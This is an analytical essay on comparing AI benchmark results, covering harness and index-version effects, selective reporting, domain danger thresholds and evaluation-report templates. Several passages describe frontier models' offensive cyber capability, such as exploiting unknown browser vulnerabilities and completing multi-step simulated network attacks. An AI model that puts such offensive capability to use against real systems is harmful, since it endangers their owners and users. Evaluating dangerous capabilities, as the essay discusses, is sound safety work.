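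Partial automation can still help earlier. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant programming would only double the pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this reasoning to Anthropic, where faster coding adds little if other parts of research are a strict bottleneck. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The limit is less strict if researchers can change how they work, for example by using faster coding to test more ideas, but it remains as long as someone still has to think of good ideas.

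## Comparing models and judging danger thresholds

Forecasts and rankings depend on comparing scores, and scores are comparable only if they come from the same test run under the same conditions. Readers should check this before they decide whether an aggregate or a domain score suits their question.

### Five checks

- **Benchmark version.** Benchmarks and indexes often keep their names when their tasks change, so a lower score may only mean that the test became harder.
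- **Harness.** The software around a model determines what it can remember and which tools it can use.
- **Effort setting.** Many models can reason for a longer or shorter time before they answer. Limits on time, attempts and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) should also match.
- **Source.** Two testers can get different results from the same model on the same benchmark.
- **Uncertainty.** A gap between two models may be no bigger than the noise in their scores.

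Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models complete tasks through a computer's command line, illustrates the last two checks. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 52.0%, a lead of 7.1 points. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives them 57.9% and 55.8%, a lead of 2.1 points.

Even the larger lead could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 66 tasks three times. A score of 59% then has a standard error of about 3.5 points if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, and about 6 points if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Task-by-task results would give a more precise comparison, because both models attempted the same tasks.

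Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. If the errors are independent and the intervals extend $h_A$ and $h_B$ on either side of the scores, the gap is larger than noise would explain when

$$|x_A-x_B|>\sqrt{h_A^2+h_B^2}$$

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Kimi K3 (154.7 to 159.7) and Claude Opus 5 (158.9 to 164.7) overlap slightly. But Claude Opus 5 is probably more capable, because the 4.3-point gap between their ECI scores is larger than the combined margin of error of about 3.8 points. Claude Fable 5 scores only 0.9 points above Claude Opus 5, with a combined margin of 4.4, so the gap is too small to tell which is more capable.

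### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

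| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in effort as well as harness. Scores in the two harnesses differ by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 points at low effort. Effort changes the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other one.

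News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra led by 54.9 points instead of 92.1. OpenAI's launch page also lists 99.9% beside 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness.

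OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understates its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. Sol's 38.3% still can't be compared fairly with Astra's 99.9%, which comes from a different set of games.

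ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a product probably cares more about the Provider Adapter result. A common interface also isn't necessarily neutral, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is unavailable. But if each developer supplies its own harness, a reader can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the harness.

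### One model, two index versions

GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3. The score fell because the index changed, not because the model got worse. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, added tests of long office projects and of reasoning about professional documents, and corrected grading errors. Version 4.3 introduced the harder Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with a broader test of business workflows.

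The table combines the older scores on OpenAI's launch page with the newer ones from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

Astra rose from fourth place in this group to joint first. Its lead over Sol was 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3, so Astra looks like a minor update or a major one depending on the version. Because the models' scores fell by different amounts, subtracting a constant can't convert old scores into new ones. A series that spans more than one version therefore requires rescoring the older models on the new version.

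The 6-point lead also comes from a few large changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, which has 10% of the weight, and that its hallucination rate, which has 5%, fell from 92% to 51%. If the index scores hallucination as 100 minus the rate, these two results account for about 4 of the 6 points. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of work from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. A firm that needs such work could therefore be worse off with Astra, despite its higher total.

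Results can change even without a new version number. On the professional document test, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 33.2% on September 4 and 31% on September 9. A report should give the date of a score as well as the version.

### Which results developers publish

Developers choose which results to publish, and a model looks better if they leave out its weak ones. Suppose two models have the same average score over 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only the ten benchmarks that most favour its model, the model will appear to lead by about 3.8 points.

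Reporting only the best setting's score has a similar effect. OpenAI states that the scores on Astra's launch page are the highest it achieved at any effort setting. If a model's true score were the same at six settings and the results had independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points, the best of the six would be about 3.8 points too high on average.

The launch page is also missing many scores. It lists five cybersecurity benchmarks but gives a score for Claude Fable 5.1 on only one. A missing score isn't evidence that a model is weak, since a competing developer may have been unable to test it or may not have tried. The page does include some results unflattering to Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

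Epoch AI's remedy is to add results that are published regardless of outcome, from its own tests and independent leaderboards. In the invented example, if the models tied on average across ten independently chosen benchmarks, adding those to the ten selected ones would halve the false lead, to about 1.9 points.

Developers may also train on the test, a problem that private questions address. In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives 45% of the weight to benchmarks with private questions or answers. After concerns that Astra might have seen the software vulnerabilities in an older benchmark, ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39.0% on the new one, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Some of each drop may come from harder vulnerabilities, so the scores don't show how much either model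 remembered.

### How far research papers trail the frontier

A comparison can also mislead because the model is old. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best available at the time. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to identify 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks. For each paper, they subtracted the highest ECI among the models tested from the ECI of the best model available at the time of testing.

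The median gap in 12,668 papers was 10.45 ECI points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year. Such a comparison needs an aggregate score because the papers cover medicine, law, programming, education and science, and most of these fields have no capability index of their own.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later.

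| Dates used | Median gap, ECI points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date when not stated | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier when not stated | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier when not stated | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The papers that state a date may differ from the rest in other ways, so 3.52 may not be the right figure for all papers. Still, the table is good evidence that papers trail the frontier, though it does little to justify quoting 10.45 as a precise distance.

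Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with Arena's Elo ratings and the Artificial Analysis index. The median gap was positive and widening on both, whichever delay they assumed. These checks use fewer papers, since Arena covers the models in 64% of the papers and Artificial Analysis covers those in 55%.

The study's result on weaker versions of models did not hold on every scale. For 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 ECI points and about 112 Elo points, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. The study cannot establish whether the zeros come from rounding, models that share a score, or some other difference between the scales. The ECI result could not have been negative, because the study counted only papers with a higher-scoring alternative.

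The median is also sensitive to small changes in release dates. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, excludes this pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so the data don't support this.

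They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A doctor can use the ECI gap as a sign that such a conclusion may be out of date, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether a newer model would do better on the paper's medical task.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Some safety decisions depend almost entirely on one domain. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it were poor at law and office work, and averaging its scores across domains would hide the danger.

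OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The April 2025 version defined the High thresholds using the reference points below.

| Domain | A model reaches High if it can | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | What they could do with tools available in 2021 |
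| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Real targets and the obstacles attackers face |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | The researchers' work in 2024 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 also used different baselines for different domains. Its first weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. The corresponding threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company tested cyber capabilities but had no formal threshold for them. It has since rewritten the policy, so these examples illustrate the method rather than the current limits.

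Fixing the baseline at a date such as 2021 or 2024 keeps later AI out of it. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 20%, 30% and 40%. Comparing each model only with its predecessor shows a gain of 10 points each time, and could miss that the success rate has quadrupled overall.

A ratio is also hard to interpret without a starting rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The internet-only group is a useful baseline because it isolates what AI adds. But a fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which would imply very different risks.

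An aggregate score may be a poor guide to whether a model has reached a danger threshold, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, but it scored 88.0% to Sol's 55.9% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what software does without its source code. OpenAI says Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Expert-led tests found that, without the public version's safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code in well-protected browsers. This is more direct evidence of danger than any index value, although the claim comes from the developer.

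### Cyber capability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber capability with time horizons, defined as the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

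The ECI showed no comparable break. It rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, close to its pace since 2024. By Epoch's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. That is close to AISI's February estimate but does not reflect the later jump.

The general index could not have measured that jump directly because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Better cyber skills could raise a model's ECI only if they also improved its results on other benchmarks. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on Epoch's separate cyber index.

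AISI calculates that the 80% horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. This small change suggests that Mythos Preview's jump was largely specific to cybersecurity. But the newest models are hard to measure with either the software or the cybersecurity tasks, so the difference between the two domains is uncertain.

AISI can't say how large the jump in cyber capability was, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take at least eight. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. A model that could do 80% of all tasks of this length would still have a 26% chance of being able to do all six, so the results don't show how much longer a task Mythos Preview could complete. There are also few human timings for these six tasks, and experts estimated the length of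 most tasks in the collection without timing anyone.

A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task lowers the scores further. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But an attacker wouldn't have to accept it. A test of danger should give the model as many tokens and as good a harness as a determined attacker could, even if the results can't then be compared with those of older models.

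AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. It later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so the difference on "The Last Ones" alone can't rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5.

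A safety report needs to identify the exact version of Mythos Preview tested, because the newer version kept the same name. The cyber ranges have no active defences, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Results from them show that models can carry out long attacks, but not how often those attacks would succeed against a defended company.

When AISI published its report, it did not know whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A regulator didn't need to settle that question before acting, because for a danger threshold, whether a model can carry out the attack now matters more than whether the next one will improve at the same rate.

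### When an aggregate can help with safety

An aggregate is usually less noisy than a domain score because it uses more tests. If each benchmark gives an independent estimate of capability with an error of 6 ECI points, the average of two has an error of about 4.2 points and the average of ten about 1.9. The general ECI also covers some models that have too few results for a domain score.

In safety work, an aggregate score is most useful for helping decide which models need a domain test. Morris and colleagues describe generality as a floor under a model's abilities and suggest it can be a leading indicator of strong abilities in particular domains. A model whose aggregate score rises sharply may have become more dangerous in a domain nobody has checked.

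In the earlier invented example, real differences in cybersecurity had a standard deviation of 7.2 points around the score predicted from the aggregate. If the danger threshold on that test is 70 and these differences follow a normal distribution, a model with a predicted score of 50 has about a 0.3% chance of being above the threshold, and one with a predicted score of 60 has about an 8% chance. When time is limited, it makes sense to test the second model first, and an 8% chance of serious danger is too high to release it untested.

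A low aggregate score can't fully rule out dangerous hacking ability, because a developer may have trained the model specifically for it. Evaluators should also give the domain test to low-scoring models that have had specialised training or unexpected cyber results. They should use the domain test result, rather than the aggregate score, to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

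## Writing the report, with a worked example

Readers can check versions, harnesses and baselines only if a report includes them. Three proposals since 2023 set out what a report should contain.

### What the proposals ask for

The first is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, Science, 2023). One of its examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on lighter-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy score without any change to the system. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, yet missed some cancers that all six found.

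Burnell and colleagues (2023) recommend reporting a breakdown alongside an aggregate score or instead of it. Researchers should break down results by any feature known or expected to affect performance, and explain how they combined scores. Benchmark designers should vary these features systematically and label them. Researchers should also publish the result for every test item, so that readers can calculate breakdowns the researchers did not plan. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

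In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) turn similar advice into a short form that lists each capability with its benchmark, metric, score and prompting method, and has no field for an overall score. They filled in the form for three models using public documents, but had to leave many cells empty. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric for any of the 13 benchmarks. For OLMo 2, an open model, the developer had published only an average of six safety tests, so readers could not tell whether the model was worse on toxicity or bias. They found no safety scores for the other two models.

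*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects existing results on a website instead of asking developers to fill in another form. The site traces each aggregate score through its benchmarks and their subdivisions to a particular metric. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500.

The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. The median benchmark had documentation for 3 of the 28 recommended fields (10.7%).

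These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database that supplies much of the documentation, so the median partly measures how complete that database is. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, but this threshold does not account for random variation. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time.

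Neither paper reports that any major developer has adopted its format. The researchers wrote the three EvalCards themselves, and *Evaluation Cards* includes models whether or not their developers cooperate. The site's one voluntary field for developers, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues plan to integrate the cards with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and are in contact with government AI institutes. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra uses neither format, although its footnotes contain some of the same information.

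### A template

The proposals overlap enough to combine into one template. The order matters because the question determines which baseline and weights are suitable.

1. State the question and who needs the answer.
2. Give the aggregate with its version, date, model setting and interval.
3. List the score in each domain beside a named baseline, and state who measured both.
4. List the domains for which the report has no results.
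5. Mark benchmarks on which scores are too close to the maximum or to zero to be informative. Epoch AI's range of 10% to 90% is a reasonable rule of thumb.
6. State the weights, and check whether the ranking changes under different ones.
7. Publish results for individual items where this is safe, and give a reason where it isn't.

A reader with two minutes can stop after the third item. The rest is for anyone who wants to challenge the conclusion.

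### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Suppose a company using Claude Fable 5.1 wants to know whether to switch to GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 is then the natural baseline, with human scores added where available.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the aggregate scores: Astra has an ECI of 166, Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. The report should add an interval, as Epoch AI does for OpenAI's older o3 (147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5). If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are as wide as the one for Claude Fable 5, the combined margin of error is about 4.6 points, and Astra's 2-point lead is too small to establish which model is more capable.

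The table gives the profile. An empty cell means that the report has no figure to enter, not that nobody has ever measured one.

| Domain and test | GPT-6 Astra | AI baseline | People | Source of Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Math ECI | 170 | | | Lee |
| Software engineering, domain ECI | 164 | 167 (Fable 5.1) | | Lee |
| Academic questions, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) | | OpenAI |
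| Command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | | OpenAI |
| Computer use, OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) | | OpenAI |
| Unstated visual cues, Humanity's Sixth Sense | 53.6% | | 93.1% | Russian news report |

OpenAI compares Astra with people only on ARC-AGI-3, where the model used actions more efficiently than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels. The table leaves out that test because Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. The visual-cue result is not on OpenAI's launch page, but I would include it because the human column would otherwise be empty.

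The 7.8-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap that size would be statistically significant on a test with about 300 questions, and this one has far more. But OpenAI doesn't say who measured Fable 5.1's score or whether the two models had the same tools.

Artificial Analysis measured Astra's score on Terminal-Bench as 59% using its own harness and 56% using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Differences between testers can reverse a ranking. On DeepSWE, another programming test, OpenAI reports Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 74.1% to 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis reports it behind by 68% to 72%.

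Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit, so the model may have completed a smaller share of the tasks. For example, it would get the same score by finishing half of them and averaging about 45% on the rest. The test covers only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI ran the test on Astra, and OSWorld's creators ran it on Claude Opus 5. The page gives no score for Fable 5.1.

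OpenAI's table has no results for speech or robot control, and no separate score for languages other than English, so the report should list these as domains without results. It should mark five results as saturated: 100% on ExploitBench, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On GPQA Diamond, all six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

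Very low scores need a note too, because they may not mean that a model could barely do the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer version of ExploitBench, but according to a footnote, it kept hitting the test's limit of 300 turns. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Also according to the footnote, some of the 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so 100% may be unattainable.

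Claude Opus 5 has scores on all three percentage tests from the launch page, so we can compare it with Astra to check how the weights affect the ranking. With equal weights, Astra averages 62.6 and Opus 5 averages 62.1. If Humanity's Last Exam counts double, Opus 5 leads 62.5 to 61.2.

Fable 5.1 has scores on only two of these tests. Its weighted average on the two is higher than Astra's unless Terminal-Bench gets more than 79% of the weight. If we use Artificial Analysis' Terminal-Bench scores instead of OpenAI's, that threshold falls to just over 50%. The ranking depends on who ran the test as much as on the weights.

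The last item in the template is missing because OpenAI's page gives only totals for its benchmarks. The company therefore can't check whether Astra fails on the kinds of task it needs done.

### Two summaries of the same model

Someone who had only the ECI could write:

> GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and the difference may be due to chance. Both are good choices for general work.

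Someone with the whole table could write:

> GPT-6 Astra is especially strong in mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 does better on hard academic questions when tools are allowed, and the evidence on software engineering is mixed. Astra is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on a test of computer use, but Fable 5.1 has no score on that test. Astra is far behind people at noticing unstated visual cues. OpenAI's launch page has no results for speech or robot control.

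Both summaries are accurate, and both describe Astra as among the best models of its time. But some readers would make different decisions depending on which summary they read.

| Reader's question | From the aggregate | From the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Should we switch for academic research with tools? | Either model will do | Probably not |
| Should we switch for programming? | Either model will do | Test both on our own code |
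| Is Astra good enough to replace a person who checks photographs? | No answer | Probably not |
| Can it control our robots? | No answer | Unknown, because OpenAI's launch page has no result |

Even a profile needs more than one source, as the programming results show. OpenAI's table puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests that list both models. Artificial Analysis scores both at 62 on its Coding Agent Index, and Epoch's domain index puts Astra 3 points behind. The three sources use different benchmarks and harnesses, which could explain the disagreement. The 3-point deficit could also be noise, because a domain ECI usually has a wider interval than the general one. A report based only on OpenAI's launch page would have recommended Astra too confidently.

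### Whether newer models have overtaken it

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models topped the ECI by November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Astra 41.4%. The article also includes a robot-control result, which the September launch page lacked. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%.

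The gap on the Artificial Analysis index is harder to state. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 57, and at 43 on its low-effort setting. Astra scored 53 in September, so the index has probably changed again. The 8-point gap is reliable only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

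Updating a single domain can be just as awkward. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a record on Terminal-Bench-Science, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's September page gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6%, which would put the new model at 73.6%, below the 74.6% that Hindustan Times reports for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. But Hindustan Times gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, which would put the new model at 77.1%, above Mythos 5.2. The 68.1% figure fits OpenAI's claim of a record better. If a report says only "9 points higher", readers can't tell which model leads.

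Models may also be scored on different numbers of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but that Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on 113. This probably doesn't change which model leads. If Fable 5.2 scored about 59%, full marks on the nine missing tasks would have raised its score by only 3 points.

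Even the newest models may not be good enough for a particular job. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An employer would learn more from that result than from another point on the index.

### Costs of a full report

A profile requires more tests than a single score. Artificial Analysis currently lists an average cost of $6.24 per task for running its index on GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. At that price, three runs of 200 tasks cost about $3,700 per domain, or $37,000 for ten domains. Human baselines can cost much more, since two experts who each spend an hour on every one of 200 tasks work 400 hours.

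Sharing item-level results reduces the expense because other researchers can reuse them instead of repeating the tests. Burnell and colleagues point to HELM, a language model benchmark whose creators published results for every item. *Evaluation Cards* also saves effort by reusing existing records. Neither approach helps with a domain that has no good benchmark.

Domain scores are also noisier than the total because each uses fewer tasks. The 2023 article recommends using larger and more varied tests, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing the features of interest in advance.

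When more tests are unaffordable, a statistical method called partial pooling can help. It moves a noisy domain score towards the value that the aggregate predicts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{predicted} + \frac{s_{\text{domain}}^2}{s_{\text{domain}}^2+s_{\text{noise}}^2}\,(\text{observed}-\text{predicted})$$

Here $s_{\text{domain}}$ is the standard deviation of real differences between models in that domain, and $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard error. Suppose the aggregate predicts a score of 60, the observed score is 70, $s_{\text{domain}}$ is 7.2 points and $s_{\text{noise}}$ is 4.9. The estimate is 66.8. Adjusting scores this way reduces the average error across many models, but it is a bad idea for danger thresholds because it would also lower the score of a model that really is unusually dangerous. The report should print the observed score in any case.

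Having more domains also gives developers more chances to find a flattering one. If two equally good models each have a 60% success rate in ten domains of 100 tasks, each will lead the other by about 11 points in its best domain through luck alone. Developers should therefore register the list of domains before testing and publish the results for all of them. This is evidently rare, since *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a registration and it was empty for every benchmark.

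Publishing details of dangerous capabilities is the hardest problem. Item-level results from a hacking test could include working attacks. During OpenAI's tests with recent software vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two that nobody had known about. OpenAI says it is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. Publishing the full record before the maintainers fix the vulnerabilities would help attackers.

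For software, a developer can publish the scores, number of tasks and baseline immediately and release the details after the flaws are fixed. For biological weapons there may be no equivalent fix, so the details may have to stay private. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results can't be released, though their examples are privacy and practical constraints rather than danger. An independent evaluator can examine the private records and publish a judgement. Dhar and colleagues include a field for the evaluator's name and a link to the assessment. This only partly solves the problem, because the public must still trust an evaluator whose evidence it can't see.
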